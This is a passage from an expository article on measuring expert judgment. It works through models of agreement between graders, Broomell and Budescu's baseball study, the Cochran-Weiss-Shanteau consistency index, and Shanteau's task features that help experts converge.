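r = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50

Training has made the experts much more consistent, with noise of only 0.1. It has also given them convictions. Each puts a weight of 0.7 on one cue and 0.1 on each of the others, so

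S = 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52

Two experts who both favour argument have identical weights, and correlate 1/1.1 = 0.91. If one favours argument and the other favours evidence, the products of their weights are 0.07, 0.07, 0.01 and 0.01, which makes P = 0.16. How well they agree now depends on the essays. When the four qualities are unrelated (c = 0),

r = (1 / 1.1) × (0.16 / 0.52) = 0.28

When the qualities tend to occur together, with a correlation of 0.5,

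r = (1 / 1.1) × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.16) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.52) = 0.69

The asymmetric version of the model, which allows the two judges to differ in noise and selectivity, also gives the agreement between an expert and a novice:

| Pair of graders | Cues uncorrelated | Cues correlate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two novices | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two experts who favour the same cue | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Two experts who favour different cues | 0.28 | 0.69 |
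| An expert and a novice | 0.47 | 0.61 |

Expertise can therefore raise or lower agreement. The experts' greater consistency alone would have raised their agreement from 0.50 to 0.91, but emphasising opposite cues can more than cancel that gain. In this example, experts who favour different cues agree less than novices do when the correlation between the cues is below about 0.22. When the cues are uncorrelated, an expert agrees more with a novice than with an expert who favours a different cue.

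A panel's average correlation depends on how many schools it contains. In a large panel divided evenly among the four possible favourites, two randomly chosen experts share a favourite a quarter of the time. The average correlation between experts is 0.44 when the cues are uncorrelated, slightly below the novices' figure, and 0.75 when the cues correlate at 0.5. Someone who saw only the 0.44 might think these graders were inconsistent, although each would reproduce their own marks almost exactly.

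High agreement can be just as misleading. Suppose that the quality the client wants correlates 0.8 with argument and 0.2 with each of the other cues, and that the cues are uncorrelated. Grades from experts who favour argument then correlate 0.82 with the desired quality, grades from novices 0.49, and grades from experts who favour evidence 0.34. Yet the grades of two experts who favour evidence correlate 0.91 with each other. These experts agree far more than the novices but are less accurate, because they consistently favour the wrong cue and give argument less than the quarter of the weight that novices give it.

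The figure of 0.50 for novices also rests on the assumption that they spread their attention evenly and make many random errors. If real beginners all marked by something obvious, such as length, they would agree at least as well as experts of a single school.

### The baseball test

Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 self-described baseball experts. All of them played in fantasy leagues, where people assemble imaginary teams of real players and score points from those players' results. They had averaged 62% correct on an earlier questionnaire about the major leagues.

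The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups, which received different sets of statistics about professional players. Participants estimated each player's worth from these statistics alone, without seeing names, so that they could not draw on what they remembered about the player. They judged 40 players in one session and another 40 a few days later, of whom 20 were repeats. The repeats showed how noisy each person was, with a median ratio of noise to signal of 0.26, equivalent to a consistency of about 0.79. Regression on each person's estimates gave the weights. With these values in the formula, the model produced the following predictions:

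| Statistics that the group received | Average correlation between statistics | Predicted agreement | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five on batters | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Four on batters, less correlated | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Four on batters, more correlated | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Five on pitchers | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The model ranked the four groups correctly and came within 0.08 of each group's average. The typical error for individual pairs of people was also 0.08. These results are good support for the idea that people combine such statistics in a roughly additive way. They are weaker evidence that the model can forecast, because the researchers estimated the weights and the noise from the same people's judgments of the same players. The groups had only three to five members each, and none consisted of novices, so the experiment could not show whether knowing baseball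 raises agreement.

The results for batters only partly support one of the paper's main conclusions. Broomell and Budescu argue from the mathematics that the correlation between cues usually affects agreement more than the judges' weights do. The two groups with four statistics fit this, since the group with the more correlated statistics agreed more. But the group with five statistics agreed less than the four-statistic group with the lower correlation, even though its own statistics were more correlated (0.61 against 0.49). Something else must have outweighed the cue correlation, such as the extra statistic or differences in how the participants weighted the statistics. With so few people, chance in the assignment to groups could account for much of this result.

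The experiment also shows that accuracy alone cannot explain the agreement. On average, participants' estimates correlated 0.66 with the players' actual values. Two judges of that accuracy could in principle correlate as low as −0.13, and with independent errors they would correlate about 0.44. All four groups agreed considerably more than that, so their members must have made some of the same errors. They all saw the same few statistics, so a player whose statistics made him look better than he was would have misled everyone in the group.

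### Whether experts must weight cues alike

Broomell and Budescu conclude that in most cases neither high agreement nor expertise requires similar weighting of cues. They accept Einhorn's requirement of reliable measurement, which is crucial in the model, and consider identifying the key cues much more important than weighting them similarly.

Part of their evidence is a simulation of four groups of 1,000 experts. Each expert judged items by eight cues that correlated 0.5 with one another, with a noise-to-signal ratio of one ninth. The groups differed in how selectively they weighted the cues. In one group, the weights were proportional to the ranks of the cues, while in another each expert used only one cue. Differences in weighting had only a modest effect on how closely the experts agreed.

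The formula shows why. In this setting, noise limits agreement to 0.90. Two judges who weight the cues in proportion to rank still correlate 0.87 when their rankings are unrelated. Both give some weight to all eight cues, and because the cues rise and fall together, so do the judges' totals. Two judges who each rely on a single cue correlate 0.90 if they choose the same one but only 0.45 if they choose different ones. Weights therefore matter a good deal for very selective judges, such as the essay experts who put a weight of 0.7 on one cue.

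The simulation also assumed that all the experts agreed on which four cues were most important and differed only in how they ranked the cues within the top four and the bottom four. Einhorn could reply that such experts already weight the cues fairly similarly. The result supports the narrower claim that experts who know which cues matter most can disagree about the exact weights and still reach similar verdicts.

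Experts who weight cues differently can be equally accurate. Suppose again that the four essay cues correlate 0.5 with each other, but that each correlates 0.6 with the quality the client wants. An expert who favours argument and one who favours evidence then both have an accuracy of 0.66, compared with 0.54 for a novice. Their grades correlate 0.69 with each other. By Einhorn's standard at least one of them fails as an expert, but it would be hard to say which, or what either should change.

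This difference is useful because experts who favour different cues have less overlap in their errors. The average of their marks correlates 0.71 with true quality, compared with 0.67 for two experts who favour the same cue, which is barely better than one expert alone. Broomell and Budescu therefore advise decision makers to look for advisers who are accurate but as uncorrelated with one another as possible. This is nearly the reverse of choosing advisers by how well they agree, although they add that nobody should recruit unreliable people merely because their opinions are uncorrelated.

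Differences in weighting matter little only when the cues are correlated or about equally informative. Robyn Dawes's 1979 work on simple linear models, on which Broomell and Budescu also rely, found that equal weights often predict almost as well as the best possible ones in problems of this kind. When one cue carries most of the information and the others are not correlated with it, weights make a large difference to accuracy, as they did for the essay experts at 0.82 and 0.34. For example, a legal brief that cites an overturned case may be excellent in every other respect. A grader who gives that flaw little weight will misjudge the brief, and Einhorn would be right to expect competent lawyers to weight it heavily.

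### When judges receive more information

Broomell and Budescu list the number of cues among the factors that raise agreement. Two experiments appear to contradict them. Researchers gave judges two, four or six test scores and found that consensus between pairs of judges fell as the number of scores rose, although in one experiment the difference between four and six scores was not significant.

The researchers traced the fall with the lens model equation, a standard tool for studying how people use cues. Applied to two judges, it gives

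agreement = G × R₁ × R₂ + a remainder

Here R₁ and R₂ measure how closely each judge follows his or her own weighting, and G measures how closely the two judges would agree if both followed their weightings perfectly. The remainder comes from uses of the cues that a weighted sum cannot describe, and it was negligible in these experiments. The formula for two symmetric judges has the same structure, with its matching factor corresponding to G and 1/(1 + d) equal to R₁ × R₂.

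Consensus fell mostly because the judges' weighted sums matched less closely. With more tests to choose from, the judges differed more in which ones they relied on. The similarity of their weightings contributed more to consensus than the judges' consistency did.

The essay experts show how this can happen. Let each expert keep a weight of 0.7 on a favourite cue and divide the remaining 0.3 equally among the others. Two experts with different favourites then correlate as follows:

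| Number of cues | Cues uncorrelated | Cues correlate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

The share each expert gives to the other's favourite cue falls from 0.3 with two cues to 0.06 with six. The decline is much steeper from two cues to four than from four to six, which may be why the later step was harder to detect in the experiments.

The claim that more cues raise agreement assumes that everything else stays the same, but the judges changed their weightings as the number of tests grew. Even when everything else does stay the same, more cues can lower agreement. Suppose two noiseless judges have a weight variance of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.5 between their weights, and the cues correlate 0.3. If the number of cues doubles from four to eight with those values fixed, the correlation between the judges given by the formula falls from 0.96 to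 0.90. The average weight has halved, so the same variance makes each judge relatively more selective.

More cues can raise agreement if judges weight them more evenly as their number grows and the cues are well correlated. If weights are proportional to rank, the judges' rankings are unrelated, and the cues correlate at 0.5, going from four cues to eight raises the noiseless correlation between judges from 0.96 to 0.97. With uncorrelated cues, the same change lowers it from 0.83 to 0.79. The effect of more information on agreement thus depends on how judges use it, and in the experiments the participants' judgments diverged.

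In the same experiments, the researchers told some judges how valid each test was and how the tests correlated with one another. An expert would be expected to know this, but the information had no significant effect on consensus. The result does not show that real training would fail, because a table of correlations is a poor substitute for years of practice with feedback. But training also teaches people to notice more, and a specialist may see six relevant features in an essay or a slide where a student sees two. Noticing more will give specialists more to disagree about unless they also learn to give those features roughly similar importance, or the features usually occur together.

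## Consistency as a rival test of expertise

In Shanteau's work on livestock judging, swine judges who evaluated the same animals twice gave scores that correlated 0.96 on average with their own earlier scores. The scores of different judges correlated only 0.50. These judges would therefore rate as excellent on a test of consistency but mediocre on a test of agreement.

The formula for two symmetric judges would allow agreement of up to 0.96 when consistency is 0.96. Observed agreement was 0.50, or 52% of that maximum, so random error explains very little of the disagreement. The judges must have looked at different features of the animals or weighted the same features differently. They may also have learned to look for different things, since *Performance-based assessment of expertise* (2002) reports subtle distinctions between the subspecialties of agricultural judges. The gap between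 consistency and agreement is unusually wide here, but judges in medicine, clinical psychology, business, auditing, personnel management, meteorology and wine judging also match their own earlier judgments better than they match one another's.

### The argument against agreement

In *The vice of consensus and the virtue of consistency*, David Weiss and Shanteau rejected Einhorn's use of agreement, arguing that agreement with other experts is neither necessary nor sufficient for expertise. It is not sufficient because people can agree on poor answers, as the graders who always chose the longer chatbot answer did.

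The claim that agreement is unnecessary needs qualifying, because graders who are all highly accurate must agree. But one grader's agreement with others also depends on how good the others are. If one doctor on a panel of five recognises a rare disease and the other four miss it, the doctor who is right has the lowest agreement on the panel. If the hospital retrained the other four, that doctor's agreement would rise even though the doctor's own judgment had not changed. Consistency avoids this problem because a researcher can measure it from one grader's scores alone.

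The disagreement among the swine judges still shows how accurate they could have been as a group. Random error limits the correlation between a judge's scores and true quality to the square root of the judge's consistency, or 0.98 for the swine judges. But agreement of only 0.50 in a large group limits the judges' average correlation with any single true scale to about 0.71. As with the sixteen management experts, either many of them were poor judges or they were judging different qualities, such as good breeding stock and good meat. Their consistency doesn't show which explanation is correct, and any poor judges can't be identified from the disagreement.

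### The CWS index

Consistency is easy to achieve without any skill. A tutor who gives every essay 62 is perfectly consistent, and the marks are worthless. Weiss and Shanteau therefore compare a judge to a measuring instrument, which has to give different readings for different things as well as the same reading for the same thing. They call the first property discrimination and combine the two in a ratio:

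CWS = mean square between items / mean square between repeats

The letters CWS stand for Cochran, Weiss and Shanteau. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that the statistician William Cochran had earlier proposed a ratio of this kind for comparing response instruments.

Suppose that two graders each score three items twice:

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 6 |
| Item 2 | 5, 6 | 5, 7 |
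| Item 3 | 8, 9 | 6, 4 |
| Mean square between items | 18 | 0.67 |
| Mean square between repeats | 0.5 | 2 |
| **CWS** | **36** | **0.33** |

Grader A's averages for the three items are 2.5, 5.5 and 8.5, and the overall average is 5.5. The squared distances from the overall average are 9, 0 and 9, which add up to 18. Doubling this, because each item has two scores, gives 36, and dividing by two, the number of items minus one, gives a numerator of 18. Each score lies 0.5 from its item's average, so the six squared distances add up to 1.5. Dividing by three, one for each pair of repeats, gives a denominator of 0.5. The ratio is 18 / 0.5 = 36.

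Grader B's averages for the three items, 5, 6 and 5, hardly differ, while the two scores for each item are two points apart. A grader who assigned scores at random would have a CWS of around 1 on a long test, but luck matters more on a test this short. If the random scores were normally distributed, about one such grader in twenty would have a CWS above 9.5, so a CWS of 5 from three items would be weak evidence of expertise.

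When a grader scores each item twice, CWS contains the same information as an ICC calculated from that grader's repeated scores:

ICC = (CWS − 1) / (CWS + 1)

Grader A's CWS of 36 corresponds to an ICC of 0.95. The swine judges' 0.96 corresponds to a CWS of about 49, provided that their scores did not drift up or down between sessions. Like any ICC, CWS depends on how varied the items are, so comparing two graders is fair only if they graded the same items.

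A low CWS limits how accurate a grader's scores can be. A CWS of 3 converts to an ICC of 0.50, so the grader's individual scores can correlate at most about 0.71 with true quality, even if the grader uses the right cues. But scores can have a high CWS and still be wrong. If Grader A had scored the items in the opposite order, with 8 and 9 for the first and 2 and 3 for the last, the CWS would still be 36.

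### Evidence from trained and untrained judges

If CWS measures expertise, trained judges should score higher on it than untrained ones. Weiss and colleagues report that experts outscored novices in reanalyses of data from medicine, auditing and personnel selection. The medical task was to judge how likely patients were to have chronic heart failure. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier study in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. A doctor's two estimates for the same case were within 10 percentage points of each other 62% of the time, but more than 20 points apart 13% of the time.

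Ergonomists, who study how work affects the body, also did well. Researchers asked 58 professionals from four occupations and 148 students in an introductory ergonomics module to read job descriptions and judge how likely the staff were to complain of disorders of the arm, hand or shoulder. The ergonomists had the highest CWS, and their lead was statistically significant over every group except the occupational health advisers. CWS rose with level of training but not with experience, so experts defined by years of service would have shown no advantage.

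Differences between professions could reflect the kind of people who enter them, so comparing the same people before and after training is more informative. Weiss, Shanteau and Harries (2006), in *People who judge people*, analysed how occupational therapy students prioritised cases before and after a course in prioritisation. The students' CWS improved considerably. Those who scored higher before the course tended to score higher afterwards and get better course grades, which suggests that CWS could help select trainees as well as test them. Familiarity with the task may explain part of the improvement.

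In simulated air traffic control, CWS fell as the number of planes increased and rose as people practised. It kept rising after accidents and other errors had stopped declining. Weiss and Shanteau (2007) likewise found CWS more sensitive to practice than counts of operational errors. Skilled controllers make so few errors that error counts hardly distinguish the competent from the very good. Among working controllers in realistic simulations, those with higher CWS had fewer separation errors, in which aircraft come too close together.

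The link with separation errors is better evidence of accuracy than the comparisons between trained and untrained people, because training can make judges more consistent whether or not it teaches them anything true. A course in astrology would probably raise its students' CWS if it taught them to apply the same rules to every birth chart. Weiss and colleagues admit a related circularity in their own comparisons, because testing whether experts score higher on the index requires assuming that one already knows who the experts are.

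### The test on tasks with known answers

Weiss and colleagues avoided that circularity in their 2009 experiments on mental arithmetic and golf putting. They asked 20 college students to estimate sums and products of two- and three-digit numbers. Each problem stayed on the screen for only three to five seconds, which discouraged exact calculation. Addition and multiplication each had three levels of difficulty, and the students answered the same 64 problems twice at each level. In the golf experiment, 12 experienced golfers each took 42 putts at a target between 1.2 and 1.5 metres away.

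The researchers first ranked the participants by accuracy, measured as their average distance from the correct answer or the target. They then ranked them by CWS and by how close each person's responses were to the group average, neither of which uses correct answers.

| Task | Participants | Rank correlation of CWS with accuracy | Rank correlation of closeness to the group average with accuracy |
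|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | 20 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Putting | 12 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

CWS therefore accounted for a moderate part of the differences in skill. The putting result is more striking because the researchers calculated CWS only from how far each ball travelled. Golfers whose distances differed between starting points, but varied little from the same starting point, tended to putt closest to the target.

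In arithmetic, CWS clearly separated the best students from the worst. When adding a two-digit number to a three-digit one, one of the strongest students had a CWS of 41, while one of the weakest had 1.0, about what random answers would produce. But the index did not reliably follow problem difficulty. The same strong student had a CWS of only 17 on the easier sums of two-digit numbers.

Closeness to the group average did better than CWS in both experiments, but the size of its advantage is uncertain because there were so few participants. For the golfers, the approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.2 to 0.9 for CWS and 0.6 to 1.0 for closeness to the average. Each person's own responses also counted towards the average, which slightly favoured the closeness measure.

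There is still good reason to expect the average to do better on such tasks. If some people guess too high and others too low, their errors largely cancel and the average lands near the right answer, so distance from the average is nearly the same as distance from the truth. This distance also reflects consistent error, which CWS does not measure. A golfer who hits every putt 20 centimetres too far can have an excellent CWS but will be far from both the target and the group.

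These results do not refute the argument that agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for expertise, but they weaken the practical case for replacing it with CWS. Agreement, which Weiss and Shanteau had criticised, identified the better performers more successfully than CWS, the measure they proposed. Weiss and colleagues accept a version of this conclusion, writing that consensual answers can effectively replace correct ones when people do the task reasonably well.

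That condition matters because, as Weiss and colleagues point out, many students could have used the same shortcut, such as rounding the numbers before multiplying them. Had they all rounded down, the average would have been too low, and the students closest to it would not have been the most accurate. The inexperienced auditors who all borrowed error rates from manufacturing made this kind of mistake. The group average also suits arithmetic and putting because everyone is aiming at the same target, which was not true of the two camps of essay graders.

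CWS has a clearer advantage when there is only one grader, or when nobody has reason to trust the group. A school with only one Latin examiner can measure that examiner's CWS but has no consensus to compare the examiner's grades with.

Mellers and colleagues instead started with people already known to be accurate, superforecasters who had finished in the top 2% in tournaments on predicting world events. In two surveys, superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and undergraduates put numbers on phrases such as "likely" and "almost impossible" in statements about possible events. The researchers counted people as consistent if their numbers for a phrase depended little on the event and if they gave narrow ranges of plausible values. They measured discrimination by the gap between the numbers people gave for "almost certain" and "almost impossible". Superforecasters equalled or beat the other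 groups on both consistency and discrimination.

This supports the idea that accurate judges tend to be both consistent and discriminating. The support for CWS is indirect because the participants did not judge the same statements twice. Superforecasters also scored higher on intelligence tests than the average forecaster, which may have helped them with both forecasting and the survey.

### Irrelevant cues

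A grader who marks essays only by word count gives different marks to essays of different lengths and the same mark to the same essay every time, so the mean square between repeats is zero and CWS is infinite. Larrick and Feiler's astrologer would also score well. Weiss and colleagues recognise that consistently discriminating by an irrelevant feature can produce a high score.

They reply that a high CWS is necessary for expertise but not sufficient, because it does not establish that a person did the task correctly. They add that researchers must know the field well enough to measure a response that reflects the central part of the task. In the air traffic studies, they eventually settled on the time aircraft took to pass through a controller's sector.

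The reply is fair, but it makes the index somewhat less appealing. CWS was supposed to help where nobody knows the right answers, yet choosing a suitable response requires someone who knows a good deal about what good work is. In the personnel data in *Performance-based assessment of expertise*, for example, the index was more informative when the researchers applied it to applicants' irrelevant attributes than to their relevant ones. Most people probably know that a recruiter should consider qualifications, while fewer manage to ignore irrelevant attributes. A good recruiter should discriminate strongly by the relevant attributes and hardly at all by the others, so the same CWS can be a good or a bad sign depending on the attribute.

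Weiss and Shanteau's later paper *Who's the Best?* (2014) names validity as a third property of expert judgment, alongside discrimination and consistency. Establishing validity requires ground truth, which is usually hard to obtain, so CWS combines only the other two. Two swine judges could therefore both score well on CWS while ranking the same pigs quite differently, and their scores would give a buyer no reason to follow one over the other.

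### Memory and repetition

To measure consistency, researchers have to show graders the same items again, and a grader who remembers the first score can repeat it. If Grader B had repeated the first scores of 4, 5 and 6 from memory, the mean square between repeats would have dropped from 2 to 0, and CWS would have risen from 0.33 to infinity without any improvement in judgment.

This problem appeared in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception* (Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, 2009), in which qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rated the risk in flying scenarios with bad weather. CWS did not differ significantly between the three groups and was unrelated to flight experience. The qualified pilots discriminated most between scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent.

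Pauley and colleagues then repeated the study with qualified pilots, adding a blocking task to make them rely less on memory. This time CWS was related to flight experience. Memory is a plausible explanation for the first result, but the second study did not include the geography students, so it could not show whether CWS would have distinguished them from the pilots with the blocking task added.

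Lee and colleagues object that asking people the same questions repeatedly takes time. One proposed alternative is to have graders compare pairs of items instead. If a grader considers essay A slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, those answers imply how A should compare with C. The difference between this implied comparison and the grader's actual one can then measure inconsistency without showing the grader the same pair twice.

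Weiss and colleagues say their method suits only behaviour that researchers can quantify and repeat under essentially the same conditions for everyone. They exclude an actor's performance and a professor's lecture, but argue that much of the routine work of professionals meets these requirements.

### Different items that deserve the same score

Broomell and Budescu agree that consistency is essential, but think Weiss and Shanteau's definition of discrimination may be too narrow because it requires a judge's evaluation to change as the item changes. When an item has many correlated cues, different combinations of them can add up to the same quality. For example, one essay may have better evidence and another a better structure, and both may deserve a 60.

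Suppose four essays deserve 50, 60, 60 and 70. An expert marks each essay twice, giving marks that are two points apart and average to what the essay deserves. The mean square between items is 133 and the mean square between repeats is 2, so the expert's CWS is 67. A second grader is just as consistent but cares too much about style, and gives the two middle essays 55 and 65 on average. For this grader the mean square between items is 167 and CWS is 83. The less accurate grader scores higher because CWS counts any difference between the marks for different essays as discrimination, whether or not the essays deserve it.

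The example also qualifies the claim that a high CWS is necessary for expertise, which holds only if the items really differ in quality. If all four essays deserved 60, a perfect grader would give them all the same mark and show no discrimination. The problem shrinks as the differences in quality grow. Including essays that deserve 30 and 90 leaves less room for spurious distinctions between the middle ones, but the researcher needs some independent reason to believe that the essays are that far apart.

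## Features of a field that let its experts converge

Agreement among experts varies greatly by field. Auditors, for example, agree with one another much more closely than stockbrokers do. Some professions may attract or train better people, but Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that competence also depends on the task. His theory has five components: knowledge of the field, the psychological traits associated with experts, the cognitive skills needed for tough decisions, the ability to use appropriate strategies, and a task with suitable characteristics. The first four describe the person, and someone who has them all can still fail at an unsuitable task.

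Shanteau proposed the theory to reconcile two bodies of research. Decision researchers had found that experts make flawed and biased judgments, while cognitive scientists had found them superior to novices in nearly every aspect of thinking. He attributed the contrast to the fields each group studied. Decision researchers had looked mainly at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had looked mainly at people who work on static problems, such as physicists.

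### Ten features of a task

The theory contrasts ten features of tasks that experts do well with ten features of tasks that they do badly:

| Favours good performance | Favours poor performance |
|---|---|
| Static material | Changing material |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about human behaviour |
| Experts agree about the material | Experts disagree about the material |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems |
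| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks |
| Feedback available | No feedback |
| Objective analysis available | Subjective analysis only |
| Problem splits into parts | Problem does not split into parts |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare |

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) summarises how Shanteau sorted professions by performance. He found evidence of expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they did some parts of their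 work well and others badly.

The formula for agreement between two judges may help explain how several of these features would work. Static material reduces random error because an unsure grain inspector can check the sample again, and a colleague can examine the same one. Two psychologists who interview a patient on different days may meet the patient in different moods. Human behaviour also depends on who is watching. An applicant may relax with one interviewer and freeze with another, so the interviewers can disagree even if both observed accurately.

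Repetition gives experts more chances to settle on stable weights, and objective analysis, such as a laboratory test, replaces an impression with a measurement everyone can share. A tolerance for error probably works through feedback, since people who are allowed to admit their mistakes can study them. Agreement about the material is an odd entry in the list. Experts who see the same features in an item will reach more similar verdicts, as Einhorn expected, but this doesn't explain why they see the same features.

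Decision aids make judges more consistent and lead them to weigh the evidence more similarly. In a study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Goldberg had 29 clinicians use personality test profiles to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and estimated by regression how each clinician weighted the test's 11 scales. On new cases, these statistical models of the clinicians were almost always more accurate than the clinicians themselves, because a model applies its clinician's weights the same way every time. If all 29 clinicians had used the same model, they would also have agreed perfectly.

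Splitting a problem into parts has a less certain effect on accuracy. Few people could guess the chance of drawing two aces in a row from a pack of cards, but many could work out 4/52 for the first ace and 3/51 for the second, then multiply them to get about 0.0045. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, report that this method makes probability estimates more coherent, meaning more consistent with the laws of probability, but did not make forecasts better calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for instance, events they consider 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. If the estimates of the parts share a bias, multiplying them makes the bias worse.

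A list of features can even make experts less accurate. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, a written list of the features visible in it, or the list followed by the photograph. Junior doctors were more accurate when they read the list first. Family practitioners and dermatologists did better with the photograph alone, presumably because they already knew where to look and the list drew their attention to irrelevant features.

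### Regularity and feedback

Daniel Kahneman's experiments exposed flaws in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied the successes of firefighters and other professionals. When they compared their views, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn them.

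Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, using cues some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock traders are in a worse position, because prices already reflect any useful public information. A regular environment can still involve chance. Poker players, for example, lose many hands but can learn which bets are favourable. Kahneman and Klein warn that an expert's confidence is no substitute for these conditions, since skilled and mistaken intuitions can feel the same.

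These conditions are about accuracy, but a simple model shows what they imply for agreement. Suppose that five uncorrelated cues account for a share R² of the variation in an outcome, and chance accounts for the rest. Two experts learn how to weight the cues separately, each from n cases with known outcomes, and each as efficiently as a statistician fitting a regression. If they then apply their weights without random error, their judgments of new cases correlate roughly

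r = R² / (R² + 5(1 − R²) / n)

The second term in the denominator comes from errors in the weights, and these errors shrink as the experts see more cases. Each expert's accuracy, measured as a correlation with the outcome, is about √(R² × r).

| Share of outcome that is predictable | Cases with feedback | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 80% | 1,000 | over 0.99 | 0.89 |
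| 5% | 100 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.21 |

In the predictable field, experts converge quickly and are accurate. In the unpredictable field, they converge slowly, but with enough feedback they agree almost as closely, even though none of them can predict much. Low regularity therefore limits accuracy permanently but limits agreement only until the experts have seen enough cases. Real people learn less efficiently than a regression, so they would need more cases than the table shows.

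Experts also have to attend to what they see. Wright and colleagues cite a study of blackjack dealers, who see thousands of hands a week but estimated the frequency of certain hands no better than lay people. The dealers apparently had no reason to keep track. Weather forecasters have almost every advantage: large amounts of data, the output of statistical models, detailed feedback, practice at stating probabilities, and users who complain when a forecast is wrong. For some kinds of weather, their forecasts were more accurate than those of the best statistical techniques then available.

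Forecasters also benefit from having no influence on the weather. In other fields, acting on a judgment can distort the feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling each patient's tongue, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease.

Einhorn's example of a busy waiter, which Wright and colleagues repeat, shows how feedback could keep experts from agreeing when their own actions influence it. The waiter gives poor service to diners who look unlikely to tip well, and their small tips then seem to confirm the prediction. Two waiters with opposite prejudices, one against students and one against businessmen, could each collect such evidence for years without converging.

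*Experts learn to disagree* (2022) presents a mathematical model of a related case, in which people receive feedback only after some decisions. Recruiting is a plausible example, because recruiters see how the applicants they hire turn out but seldom hear what became of those they rejected. A recruiter whose first few hires from one college do badly may stop hiring from it, and will then never find out that those hires were unrepresentative. A luckier colleague keeps hiring from the college and comes to trust it. In the model, opinions diverge with experience in this way, and people grow biased towards the options that bring less feedback, which for recruiters would mean rejection. The model shows that experience can increase disagreement among experts, but finding out how often it does would require data from real careers.

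### Agreement across fields

Reviews by Shanteau and by Broomell and Budescu cite the following correlations between experts:

| Experts | Correlation between experts |
|---|---|
| Sports forecasters | 0.84 to 0.97 |
| Economic modellers | 0.82 to 0.96 |
| Physicians | 0.76 to 0.79 |
| Auditors | 0.68 to 0.76 |
| Advertising forecasters | 0.60 |
| Pathologists | 0.55 |
| Swine judges | 0.50 |
| Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers | 0.40 or below |

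The lower half of the table partly fits the theory, since clinical psychologists and stockbrokers are on the list of poor performers. The top fits badly, because economies and sports teams change constantly, depend on human behaviour and are hard to predict, yet their forecasters agree more closely than physicians or auditors. This is probably because the forecasters use the same published statistics, which tend to rise and fall together. The result is also consistent with the learning model, because sports forecasters regularly see final scores. Either way, features that raise agreement need not raise accuracy by the same amount.

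Experts cannot agree with one another more than they are individually consistent unless they share random errors, so forecasters whose judgments correlate 0.97 with one another must also be very consistent. Stockbrokers whose judgments correlate 0.40 could be inconsistent, or each could consistently apply a different theory of the market.

In *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, Robert Ashton (2012) compared wine judging with medicine, clinical psychology, business, auditing, personnel management and meteorology. In all seven fields, experts were more consistent with themselves than with one another. Both consistency and agreement were substantially lower on average in wine judging than in the other six fields, and Ashton concluded that there was little reason to regard experienced wine judges as experts.

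Wine judging is a difficult case for a theory that experts converge more when they judge static things than when they judge human behaviour. A wine changes little during a tasting, and competition judges taste many wines. But nothing that happens later can prove that a wine deserved a gold medal, so judges get little feedback on their scores. Wine judging therefore suggests that static material and repetition are not enough by themselves to make experts converge. Tasting may also add random error if a judge's palate tires over a long session.

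Another possible explanation is that producers enter only their better wines. The wines in a competition would then be fairly similar, and this alone would lower the coefficients for both consistency and agreement. Ashton also found very large differences between individual judges in every field. Some wine judges may well be more consistent than some auditors, so a low average for the profession is a poor reason to dismiss a particular judge.

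### Whether the sorting of fields was fair

Shanteau first reviewed the evidence on which professions perform well, then looked for features that separated them from the rest. An explanation found this way will fit the cases that suggested it. With only eighteen professions, anyone free to choose the features could probably find several that separate the good performers from the others. A stricter test would rate new fields on the ten features before anyone measured how well their experts perform.

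Even if the theory passed that test, it would be hard to say which features matter. Physics has static material, objective analysis, problems that split into parts and plenty of feedback, while clinical psychology lacks most of these, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of any one feature. Fields that have some of these features but not others are more useful. Weather forecasters do well although the atmosphere is always changing, so static material is not necessary. It is also not sufficient for good calibration, since Wright and colleagues cite a 1923 study in which maize judges were poorly calibrated although the maize they assessed was static.

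Comparing tasks within one profession would be fairer still, because the people and their training stay the same. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are expert in only some of their activities, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors may be good with "hard" data such as accounts receivable but much worse with "soft" data such as signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. These contrasts support the theory better than the lists of professions do, although the remark about auditors rests on a personal communication from Shanteau.

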